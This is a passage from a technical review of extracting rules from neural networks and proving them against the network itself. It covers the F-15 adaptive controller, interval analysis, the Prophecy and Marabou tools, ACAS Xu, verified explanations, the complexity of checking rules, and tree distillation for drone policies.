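| Sideslip (degrees) | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| Pitch response to angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
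| Pitch response to canards (small forward wings) | −0.0026 to 0.0030 | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.0080 to 0.0167 |
| Pitch response to tail surfaces | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitch response to pitch rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boxes do not meet. Cells 1 and 2 are separated by about 0.0002 in Mach number, about 7 feet in altitude and about 0.01 degrees in angle of attack. An aircraft at Mach 0.7739 is in neither box, although the network always has a closest neuron and produces an output.

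The combinations of variables leave much larger gaps than these slivers. From cell 1 to cell 3, speed rises while altitude and angle of attack fall, as if the simulated aircraft had picked up speed in a descent. The three boxes lie along that path and together fill only about 8% of the smallest box that would enclose them. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the condition at which Williams analysed the flight manoeuvre, none of the three rules applies, whatever the values of the other two variables. Cell 1 covers the right speed but starts 271 feet above that altitude, and the other two cells start at higher speeds. A rule for another cell may cover that condition, but a reviewer would have to look for it.

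There is also no fidelity figure for the flight rules. Darrah and colleagues wrote that accuracy was harder to determine for continuous outputs than for flower species. They planned to measure how much of the input domain the rules covered and how far the boxes differed from the true cell boundaries.

### What the reviewers did with the rules

Darrah and colleagues compared the extracted rules with the project's specification of the software and its interfaces, and with a more detailed description of the interfaces. The specification set ranges for the inputs, so the reviewers could check the ranges in the rules directly against them. This let them trace part of a requirement to something inside the network, which they could not have done by reading the network's code. They judged the comparison worthwhile but did not report that it uncovered any faults in the F-15 network.

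Darrah and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of a fault that the rules might reveal. If a developer starts the network with two neurons at zero, these lie far from any condition in which the system should operate, and they could distort the cells. The researchers expected the distortion to appear as input ranges beyond the permitted limits. This seems doubtful with the algorithm as printed, because each range runs from the smallest to the largest recorded input in a cell, so it can exceed a limit only if a recorded input did. A neuron left at zero that was never the closest to any input would produce no rule. Comparing the neurons' positions with the limits would be a more direct test.

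Similar caution applies to the output ranges, because the algorithm appears to build them in the same way, from the output values recorded for each group of training inputs. If so, a reviewer who finds the ranges acceptable learns that the training data were acceptable, but learns about the network only to the extent that it reproduces those data.

Another suggested use of the rules was to check for smooth transitions. A controller should not receive sharply different derivatives when the aircraft crosses from one cell into the next, but the project had no precise requirement for this. In the printed rules, the response to the canards climbs steadily and its ranges almost touch. The response to angle of attack rises in cell 2 and falls in cell 3, and its ranges also nearly meet, at about 0.405. This is reassuring, but the ranges don't rule out jumps within a cell. In cell 3, the response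 to angle of attack could jump from 0.274 to 0.405 between two nearby inputs without breaking the rule.

An expert might question the two rows of zeros. If the outputs are corrections, as they were in the flown system, zero may mean that the fixed network's figures needed no adjustment. It may also mean that the network never received usable data about those derivatives. The rules do not show which explanation is right, and Darrah and colleagues do not discuss the zeros.

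Their other ideas concerned a network in operation. An engineer could extract rules to record the state of the network, then repeat the extraction later to see how learning had changed it. If simulated failures pushed the aircraft beyond the expected input ranges, rules extracted under those conditions would show where the team needed more simulation. Comparing them with earlier rules might also show whether the network had retained what it had learned before the failure. Each set of rules describes the network only at the moment of extraction, as the input that switched from B to A illustrates.

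Darrah and colleagues also proposed passing the rules to a model checker but did not report doing so. The gaps would have been an obstacle, because a model checker needs a defined result for every input it considers, and the printed boxes leave many inputs uncovered.

### Exact rules and their cost

Exact rules for the cells do exist. In the two-neuron example, "if 3x + 2y is less than 2.3, the input belongs to A" is true everywhere. The condition comes from setting the squared distance to A below the squared distance to B. The squared terms in x and y cancel, leaving a straight boundary. For neurons at positions *a* and *b*, with any number of inputs, an input *x* is closer to *a* when

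2(*b* − *a*) · *x* < |*b*|² − |*a*|²

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. A full rule for a cell requires one such condition for each neighbouring cell.

Darrah and colleagues wanted to capture the cells more closely, but warned that explicit descriptions might become so complicated that they would be no easier to understand than the network's weights. Counting the numbers in a rule for the pitch network supports their concern. The network has four inputs, so a box rule has eight limits, but an exact rule for a cell with eight neighbours has eight conditions, each with four coefficients and a threshold, for a total of 40 numbers. The positions of the nine neurons involved take only 36. Each condition also combines speed, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip in a single sum, which a pilot or an aerodynamicist would struggle to compare with a requirement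 about any one of them.

The group nevertheless produced an exact, geometric method in 2005. Elsarrar's 2019 dissertation, *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, which Darrah supervised at West Virginia University, reports that the method's rules agree with the trained network 100% of the time. People cannot easily understand the rules, but a computer can run them in place of the network, preserving its behaviour as it was when they were extracted. Engineers can also use them to refine the readable rules.

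A reviewer therefore has two descriptions of the same network, the boxes for reading and the exact rules for analysis. The exact rules would suit a model checker far better.

### The argument for a formal method

Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks*, classed rule extraction with formal methods, an established group of engineering techniques. They defined formal methods as the use of techniques from formal logic and discrete mathematics in the specification, design and construction of computer systems and software. Describing software formally lets engineers verify and validate it more thoroughly.

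Taylor and Darrah argued that rule extraction "fits the basic definition" of a formal method, although the literature had not identified it as one. It uses techniques from formal logic to formalise a neural network, so engineers can examine the network more completely than before. Taylor and Darrah also identified several areas in which it could help with verification and validation.

Whether rule extraction counts as a formal method depends largely on how broad the definition is. The definition covers the techniques and their purpose but does not require a proof that the rules match the network, so even the box rules might qualify, despite their gaps. Huth and Ryan's division of formal verification is stricter, since it includes a method for establishing whether a property holds. The proposal can also be tested against current standards, but in 2005 there was little to measure it against.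 In *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2006), which grew out of a contract from a NASA centre for independent software checking, Taylor wrote that no standards existed for verifying and validating systems based on neural networks.

The book includes a chapter called "Rule Extraction as a Formal Method", alongside others on stability, visualisation, automated test generation and monitoring during operation. A year later, Pullum, Taylor and Darrah's *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (2007) linked the research to established practice by supplementing IEEE Standard 1012-1998, a general standard for software verification and validation. It covers a project from management and acquisition to operation and maintenance. Rule extraction is one of its 13 areas of consideration for adaptive systems, but the heading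 no longer includes the term "formal method". Engineers could use rule extraction as one source of evidence among many without first deciding whether it was a formal method.

### After the first F-15 system

The F-15 project switched to another type of network, which adjusted the controller's commands directly. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe how NASA prepared it for flight in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The team wrote a test procedure for each "shall" statement in the test plan, simulated failures and had pilots evaluate the system in a simulator. The paper does not list rule extraction among the tests.

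The team also limited the damage a bad command from the network could do. When they inserted an extreme pitch-up command, the original safety monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. A new limiter held the load to about 2.3 g. This protection works even if no one understands what the network has learned, which is useful when the network may learn something different on the next flight.

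In 2004, Darrah and colleagues announced a NASA-funded feasibility study for software that would extract rules for verification and validation. The group's later book chapter, *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, still presented such a tool as the ultimate goal. The tool would take a formal specification of a trained network, translate it into rules and help engineers monitor the network's state.

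At West Virginia University, Elsarrar applied the box rules to 517 records from a park in Portugal to predict forest fires. The best network that used all the available inputs had 12 cells and was right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for its rules. A network that used only the day of the week and the rainfall was right 82% of the time, but its rules were right only 66% of the time, which is a reason not to judge a network by its readable rules. The 82% may be partly due to chance, since Elsarrar had tried more than a hundred combinations of inputs.

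Elsarrar also reversed the procedure, turning an expert's rules into starting positions for the neurons. The centre of each box becomes a reference point, which training then adjusts. Extracting rules again shows how the data have changed the original ones. On the iris data, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 92.4% to 94.7% for the network and from 90.2% to 94.2% for the extracted rules. But no botanist took part, and the starting rules resembled ones already extracted from iris data, so they may have contained information about the test flowers. A second study, on mortality in US counties, used rules from a social scientist who knew the data. One rule predicted high mortality where religious membership was low, violent crime was common, many homes were vacant and many adults had no health insurance. Elsarrar found that starting from these rules could improve the network's accuracy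 too.

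## How can a rule be proved to hold of the network itself?

The box rules for the F-15 network came from recorded inputs, and no later step checked them against the network's behavior between or beyond those inputs. Proving a rule means reasoning from the network's weights about every input that meets the rule's condition. An extraction method then only has to propose good candidate rules, and a separate check establishes which are true.

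### Intervals and contradictions

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) describes validity interval analysis, a method that can prove a rule holds of the network itself. The method gives each neuron an interval that must contain its value, then narrows the intervals by working forwards and backwards through the network. To test a rule, it assumes that some input meets the rule's condition but produces an output that violates its conclusion. If the narrowing leaves a neuron with no possible value, no such input exists and the rule is true of the network.

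Thrun used networks with a smooth, S-shaped activation function, but the same steps work with ReLU. Take an invented network whose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The first rule to test is "if both inputs are at least 0.8, y is positive". Under that condition, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0.6 and 1, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. Combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ gives a lower bound of 0.4 for y, and the opposite combination gives an upper bound of 1. The rule's negation requires y to be zero or less, which is outside this interval, so the rule is proved.

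The rule "if both inputs are at least 0.6, y is not negative" is harder to prove. Here h₁ lies between 0.2 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, so the interval for y runs from −0.2 to 1, which neither proves nor disproves the rule. A y of −0.2 would need both h₁ = 0.2, which occurs only when both inputs are 0.6, and h₂ = 0.4, which occurs only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.6. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it treats the two neurons as independent. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved an impossibility theorem for interval analysis that applies even to networks that classify only three points.

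Splitting the region into two cases proves the rule. If x₁ is at most x₂, then h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is greater than x₂, both neurons are active and

y = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 1,

which is also at least 0.2. In each case every neuron is known to be on or off, and the network becomes an ordinary linear formula.

Thrun's backward phase can prove the same rule without splitting:

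1. Assume that the rule is false, so that y is negative and h₁ is smaller than h₂.
2. Since h₂ is at most 0.4, h₁ must be below 0.4 too. Since h₁ is at least 0.2, h₂ must be above 0.2.
3. Work back to the inputs. Their sum is now at most 1.4 and their difference at least 0.2, so 2x₂ is at most 1.2. That leaves x₂ = 0.6 and x₁ = 0.8 as the only candidate.
4. Work forwards again. This input gives h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 0.2 and y = 0.2, which is not negative. The assumption has led to a contradiction.

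For larger networks, Thrun calculated the bounds with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The analysis is sound because it removes only impossible values, but it is incomplete. Thrun pointed out that it handles one layer of weights at a time, which makes the intervals wider than necessary and can prevent it from proving a true rule.

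A third rule shows why a proof is useful. Suppose every recorded example has an x₂ of at least 0.5. The rule "if x₁ is at least 0.8, y is not negative" then fits all the data, and a method that extracts rules from data could well return it. But the rule fails wherever x₂ is below 0.5, which is half of the region it covers. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, for example, y is −0.8.

### Proved rules for a robot arm

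Thrun mainly generated rules by starting from a single input, for which running the network is enough to prove the rule. The program then widened the permitted range of each input variable a little at a time and kept a wider rule only if the analysis proved it. Thrun also described the opposite search, which starts from the rule "everything belongs to this class" and keeps dividing any rule it cannot prove.

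In the main experiment, a network learned from 8,192 examples to predict the tip position of a five-jointed industrial arm from its joint angles. The arm stood on a table, so some joint settings would drive the tip into the tabletop. Thrun wanted rules that separate these settings from the safe ones. One search began with a safe posture and ten limits, an upper and a lower limit for each joint. Widening the limits removed eight of them and left the rule "if joint 2 is at most 90.5 degrees and joint 3 is at most 27.3 degrees, the posture is safe". This rule covers 17.1% of all joint settings.

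Few of the other rules were as general. In Thrun's table of averages, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the joint settings, 100 rules covered 47.8%, 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which does not fit these figures.) The boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, so filling the space next to it takes smaller and smaller boxes. Proving the rules therefore makes them trustworthy but doesn't keep the rule set short. Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into accurate and compact rules.

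The proofs also concern the network's prediction, not the arm. If the network predicts the wrong tip height for some posture, the arm can still hit the table under a proved "safe" rule. Engineers would have to compare the network with the real arm separately.

Maire (2000), in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis*, noted that refining and checking rules with this method can take a lot of computation. An alternative method, from Maire (1999), *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, starts with a set of outputs and calculates back through the layers to find which inputs produce them. The result is a union of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides), and its fidelity can be made as high as the user wants. Higher fidelity presumably requires more polyhedra, so there is still a trade-off between exactness and readability.

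### Prophecy: guesses from the hidden neurons

Thrun suggested that a decision tree could supply candidate rules for the analysis to check. Prophecy, a tool that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed with colleagues elsewhere, uses a tree to propose rules and a solver to check them. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presented the finished tool. Its trees test the values of the network's hidden neurons instead of its inputs.

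Prophecy runs a set of examples through the network and records the value of each neuron in a chosen layer, either exactly or as on (above zero) or off. It then builds a decision tree that predicts the outcome from these records. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is a list of conditions on neurons. If all the training examples on a path have the same outcome, the path becomes a rule. The tool tests the rules on new examples and can pass the rules to Marabou, a solver for neural networks.

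In the invented network, one such rule is "if h₂ is off, y is not negative". It holds for every input, because y then equals h₁. It covers the half of the input square where x₁ is at most x₂. But suppose all the training inputs that switch on both neurons happen to have an x₂ of at least 0.5. The path "h₁ on, h₂ on" then also contains only outcomes that are not negative, and Prophecy would turn that path into a rule. The input (0.9, 0.3) breaks this rule, since h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.6 and y is −0.4.

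Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated the tool in 2025 on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The table gives three of the rules. Precision is the share of images meeting a rule's conditions that also have the outcome the rule predicts. Recall is the share of images with that outcome that meet the rule's conditions.

| The network's answer, according to the rule | Training images meeting the conditions | Precision in training | Precision in testing | Recall in testing |
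|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, correctly | 917 | 100% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| 5, correctly | 4,332 | 100% | 100% | 78.18% |
| A wrong digit | 54 | 100% | 80% | 30% |

The training column is always 100% because Prophecy discards every path with mixed outcomes, so it is no evidence that a rule is true. In the test set, some images meet the conditions of the first and third rules but not their conclusions, so those rules are false as stated. The second rule passed every test, but so did the false braking rule in the hundred lucky draws.

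A solver cannot check the rules' full conclusions, because whether an answer is correct depends on which digit the writer intended, and the network's weights do not contain that information. The solver Marabou can check only whether the network answers "2" or "5", so it cannot check any part of a rule about wrong answers.

The gap between training and testing was much wider for a large model. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict whether it would label pictures of cars and trucks correctly. They recorded 263,168 values per picture from one layer of the model's image encoder, which is a transformer. A rule for correct answers and one for wrong answers both had 100% precision in training, but 67% and 36% in testing. With so many neurons to choose from and only a few hundred pictures, a tree can easily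 find conditions that separate the examples by coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues saw potential in these rules but did not report proving them.

### What Marabou proved about the digits

For a given digit, Prophecy takes the rule with the most training images behind it and asks Marabou, for each of the nine other digits, to find an input on which that digit scores higher. If Marabou shows that there is none for any of the nine, the proof is finished. The search has up to three rounds:

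1. Marabou searches a box. Each pixel may vary between the lowest and highest value it has in the training images that satisfy the rule, and each neuron in the chosen layer has similar limits.
2. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the layer's neurons at the values they take for one particular image.
3. If that also fails, Prophecy fixes the pixels too, which leaves a single image.

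The third round always succeeds because it only confirms the network's output for an image it has already processed. Gopinath and colleagues included this round so that the procedure always ends. The region covered by a proof can therefore be anything from a large box to a single image, so calling a rule "proved" means little without giving the region's size.

Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in the first round, in 15 seconds. The rule refers to a layer with ten neurons, one for each digit, which appears to be the output layer itself. It requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and the neurons for eight of the other digits to stay below 1,800. These conditions alone guarantee that 5 scores higher than those eight, so the solver only had to rule out the 9, whose limit is 2,664. The proof therefore adds little to what the rule's conditions already guarantee. The rule for the digit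 2 concerns the layer before, where there is more to prove. In the first round Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes.

Even a success in the first round proves a claim about the box, not the extracted rule. The box encloses the training images that satisfy the rule, but a new image can satisfy the rule and have a pixel outside the box. In the invented network, the data for "if x₁ is at least 0.8, y is not negative" would give a box with x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. A solver would correctly prove that y is not negative anywhere in this box. The extracted rule would still be false, because it does not restrict x₂. An engineer who used the result would have to replace the rule with the box.

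Darrah and colleagues built their boxes for the F-15 network in the same way. The solver is the important addition because it turns a box that only summarises data into a statement about the network's behaviour on every input in that box.

### Proofs for a collision-avoidance network

The 2019 experiments also covered a more demanding case, ACAS Xu, which advises drones on how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of its 45 networks, which has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, using Reluplex, the solver that preceded Marabou. A tree over the fifth layer produced a pattern for the advice "clear of conflict", and 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs satisfied it. Reluplex could not prove that the pattern always leads to this advice, but within five minutes it proved this for a stricter version that constrains 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

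They also derived rules about the inputs. Fixing every neuron up to some layer as on or off makes that part of the network linear, and the inputs that share the pattern form a region with flat sides. Reluplex proved 3,600 such rules, at an average of one minute each. Together, the rules covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about one and a half per rule. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledged that input rules often apply to very few cases, sometimes to little more than the example that produced them.

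They fitted boxes inside these regions to make them readable. The boxes are safe to use because every input in them has the proved outcome. Experts on the system confirmed that some of the resulting rules were valid and new to them. One such rule gives "clear of conflict" for a range of distances, bearings and speeds of the drone, but only when the other aircraft's speed is exactly 300.

The rules were more useful as intermediate steps in a proof. To prove that every input in region A leads to "clear of conflict", the solver can first prove that every input in A produces the layer pattern, and then that the pattern always produces that advice. Each step involves only part of the network. For one requirement this took seven minutes, against 31 minutes for a direct proof. Reluplex could not prove a second requirement directly in 12 hours. No single pattern covered that requirement's whole region,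 so Gopinath and colleagues used the proved boxes to help divide it and ran many checks in parallel, the longest of which took two hours and ten minutes. It does not matter here that the rules are long or narrow, because nobody has to read them.

### Proved rules about one input

A separate line of research uses a solver to explain a single decision. The solver finds an abductive explanation, a set of input variables that guarantees the same output as long as they keep their values. For the input (0.9, 0.9) in the invented network, keeping x₂ at 0.9 guarantees that y is not negative, whatever x₁ is. Keeping only x₁ at 0.9 is not enough, because x₂ could fall to 0. The explanation gives the rule "if x₂ is 0.9, y is not negative", which is true of the network but covers only a line across the square.

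Images have hundreds of variables, and most researchers make the problem manageable by letting the variables that the rule doesn't fix vary only slightly. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this for digits and traffic signs. A FAME explanation amounts to the rule "if these pixels have the same values as in this picture, and every other pixel is within 0.05 of its value in this picture, the network predicts the same digit". For traffic signs the margin is 0.01.

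Deciding which pixels to release is difficult because two pixels can be harmless alone but change the answer together. Testing each pixel separately and then releasing all that passed would therefore be unsound. FAME calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could shift the result toward another class, and releases pixels only while the sum of these limits is too small to change the answer. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier program that uses Marabou. The table shows averages per image; fewer fixed values mean a more general rule.

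| Network | VeriX+: values fixed | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: values fixed | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave more general rules on three. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper design for which this had not been feasible. But even the best result in the table fixes 122 of the 784 pixels in a digit. Such a rule can help someone understand one decision, but it covers almost no other inputs, and a reviewer could not build a description of the network from such rules.

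When a solver runs out of time on a variable, the usual procedure includes that variable in the explanation even though no counterexample was found. In an example from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), a network classifies tumours from nine measurements. The usual explanation contained three of them, but the solver had found a counterexample for only one and had run out of time on the other two. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the variables into those that provably do not matter, those with a counterexample, and those that remain unknown. On a digit network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the usual explanation of one image covered a large part of the picture. The pixels with counterexamples formed a small group that pointed to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

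*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a program that lets the user choose which mistake to examine, because some matter more than others. For a picture of a stop sign, the user might name "60 kph" as the dangerous alternative. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that answer. It then finds the largest number of top-ranked pixels that can all vary within a set margin without the score for "60 kph" reaching the score for "stop". The guarantee holds only for that picture with its other pixels unchanged, and the network could still give a third answer.

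A rule derived from one input can also cover inputs far from it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) derives such rules with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that applies when two statements cannot both be true. Here the first statement is "the input is exactly this example" and the second is "the network gives a different answer". From the proof that they conflict, the technique derives a third statement that follows from the first and still conflicts with the second. For the input (0.9, 0.9) in the invented network, one such statement is "x₂ is at least 0.5", which is a true rule covering half the square.

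Labbaf and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical measurements. The resulting rules can combine variables, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level, and often cover many patients at once. The rules took 0.04 seconds each to generate but contained 51 inequalities on average. Simplifying them reduced the average to about four but took 17 seconds per rule. For a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, the rules had at least 209 inequalities, and simplification timed out.

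People who receive an unfavourable decision often want to know what would have changed it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how to answer with a proved rule. Most programs that answer this question return one altered input, which may not work if anything else changes too. The paper's method instead identifies which variables to change, which to leave alone, and which no longer matter. In the invented network, y is negative for the input (0.8, 0), and changing x₂ to 0.9 guarantees that y is not negative, whatever happens to x₁. The same rule explained the input (0.9, 0.9). The paper proves that this connection between counterfactual and abductive explanations is general, so existing programs for abductive explanations can do most of the computation. In tests on ReLU networks and sets of decision trees, the method was fast enough for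 practical use.

### How hard checking can become

Wurm (2025) studied how difficult the check is in principle for M-of-N rules and three other kinds in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*. An interval rule limits each variable separately, as the box rules do. An oblique rule can combine variables, as in "if x₁ is at most x₂". A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, for example "if the car brakes at some speed, it also brakes at any higher speed with the same gap".

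For ReLU networks, Wurm proved that checking any of the four is co-NP-complete, so every false rule has short evidence against it that a computer can check quickly. No known method quickly confirms every true rule. Finding one would also give quick methods for a large class of other problems, methods that decades of research have not produced.

The short evidence that a rule is false is a list of which neurons are on and which are off for some counterexample. When the neurons are fixed in those states, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a matching counterexample exists. Proving that a rule is true may mean excluding every possible list. The invented network has two neurons and at most four lists, while the ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ lists.

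To show that this difficulty is unavoidable, Wurm translated a famously hard problem, 3SAT, into rule checking. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy all the clauses at once. The translation builds a network as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two neurons represent "a" and "not a". The first is above zero only if the input is above one half, and the second only if it is below.
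2. Each clause becomes a value that adds up its three parts and cuts off the sum at 1. It is zero if all three parts are false.
3. The output adds up the values of all *q* clauses, subtracts *q* − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. It reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true exactly when no choice of values satisfies all the clauses. A fast method for checking even this simple interval rule would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, so a typical rule may still be easy to check, as the one-minute proofs for ACAS Xu illustrate. But it does mean that better programming will not eliminate all timeouts like those for the digit 2.

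Extracted rules had been verified before Wurm's work. Thrun proved interval rules three decades earlier, and Gopinath and colleagues proved thousands of rules in 2019. Wurm mistakenly wrote that, as far as the author knew, nobody had attempted this. Wurm's contribution was showing how difficult each kind of rule is to check and extending the question from single rules to whole sets.

### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

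In Wurm's terms, a set of rules is consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for every input. For a network with one input, the rules "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" and "if x is at least 0, the output is 0" form a consistent and exhaustive set. Without the second rule, the set is still consistent but no longer exhaustive, because it doesn't determine the output for positive inputs. If the second rule is instead "if x is at least −1, the output is 1", the set is exhaustive but inconsistent, because an input of −0.5 would need two different outputs.

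Both properties describe only the rules, so neither shows that the rules are true of a particular network. Wurm proved that rules with clearly separated conditions are always consistent, provided that each conclusion allows some output. The three printed rules for the F-15 network pass that test because their boxes do not touch, but they would also pass with invented output ranges. Inconsistency, however, does show that a rule is wrong. If two rules apply to the same input but have different conclusions, as can happen with ECLAIRE, at least one of them is false of the network, and no solver is needed to show this.

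Finding such conflicts in a large set can still be difficult. Wurm proved that for interval, oblique and M-of-N rules, deciding whether a set is consistent and deciding whether it is exhaustive are both co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking a single rule. Both questions are easy for monotonicity rules. A network that always gives the same output obeys all of them, whatever that output is, so a set of such rules is always consistent and never exhaustive.

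Wurm's last theorem shows that a finite set of interval, oblique and M-of-N rules can be both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network's output is the same for every input. This is because the output of any other ReLU network rises or falls steadily across some small region, which can be chosen so that each rule applies to all of it or none of it. Shifting the outputs slightly within that region creates a different network that produces no new output values there. Every rule that held before still holds, so the rules cannot be used to distinguish the two networks.

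The theorem applies to numerical outputs, such as the F-15 network's corrections. Rules for a yes-or-no decision can be less precise. In the invented network, y is not negative if x₂ is at least 0.5 or x₁ is at most x₂, and it is negative for all other inputs. These two rules give the sign of y for every input but not its value, which would be enough if the sign decided whether a car brakes.

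## If only the extracted rules are checked, what is known about the network?

Checking only the extracted rules proves something about the surrogate they form, which is a different function from the network. It is much easier than checking the rules against the network, because a program can analyse a decision tree or an automaton quickly. Proving that a rule is true of the network can take a solver hours, and sometimes the solver runs out of time.

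If the braking network's surrogate is the tree that brakes whenever the speed is above 0.6, an engineer who checked only the tree would accept a false property of the network and reject a true one. The tree satisfies the property "if the speed is above 0.6, the car brakes", but the network does not. At s = 0.7 and g = 0.9, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.2 and y is −0.4, so the network does not brake. A second property, "if the gap exceeds the speed by at least 0.2, the car does not brake", is true of the network, but the tree violates it at the same input because the speed is above 0.6.

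Engineers can close this gap by proving that the rules hold for the network itself, as Thrun did, or by having a model checker query the network directly. If they want to keep working with a surrogate, they can measure how much it differs from the network, correct it using the network's outputs, or use it in place of the network.

### Measuring the gap in a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured the gap for teams of three, five and seven simulated drones. Each team has 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 by 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within range. The neural networks that choose the moves were trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with rewards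 for captures and penalties for events such as collisions.

Getting from these networks to a verdict took four steps:

1. Describe each situation by up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. For each drone, train a decision tree on 100,000 recorded decisions to predict the network's move. With five drones, each tree contained about 1,800 questions and agreed with the network on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2%.
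3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of events. The drones start at random positions. Because the trees are imperfect, the model sometimes replaces a tree's move with a random one, more often at end points where the tree had matched the network less well.
4. Calculate the collision probability for two drones at a time, because a model of the whole team would be too large. Statistics from 1,000 further episodes stand in for the other drones. The probability that any two drones collide cannot exceed the sum over all pairs, of which a team of five has ten.

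The five-drone model met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. It failed the requirement to capture all three targets in at least half the episodes and one about how clearly the drones divide their roles. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results for six properties.

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Network, simulated |
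|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

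The verdict is the same in every row, and the figures for safety are close. Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each difference is larger than the margin of error given beside it. For minimum separation, for example, the difference is 0.6 points and the margin 0.29. The tree model therefore does differ measurably from the network, although not by much. (The paper also gives the networks' success rate at the task as 73.8%, without explaining how this fits with full capture in only 48.2% of episodes.)

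In all six rows the network did better than the tree model, perhaps because the random moves in the model disrupt the team. An error in this direction does not compromise safety, because the model overstates the risk, but the method does not ensure that errors will go this way. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone. They think this is why the collision figures match better than those for full capture.

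It is also unclear what the tree model added, since the simulation alone put the network's collision rate at 0.2%, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points, which is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A surrogate would be more valuable for events too rare to appear in 10,000 episodes, but a simulation of that size could not confirm that the surrogate matches the network on those events.

### How much a small disagreement can matter

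Errors that are rare in single decisions can add up over an episode. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) accordingly classifies verification methods partly by whether they cover one step or many. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that relates the one-step and many-step cases.

Start the network and the tree from the same position in two copies of the simulation. As long as they choose the same moves, the two copies stay identical. The network can have a collision that the tree avoids only if the two have disagreed at some earlier step. The probability of at least one disagreement is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of disagreeing at each step. If the average disagreement rate is ε and an episode has H steps, that sum is H × ε, so

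network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε

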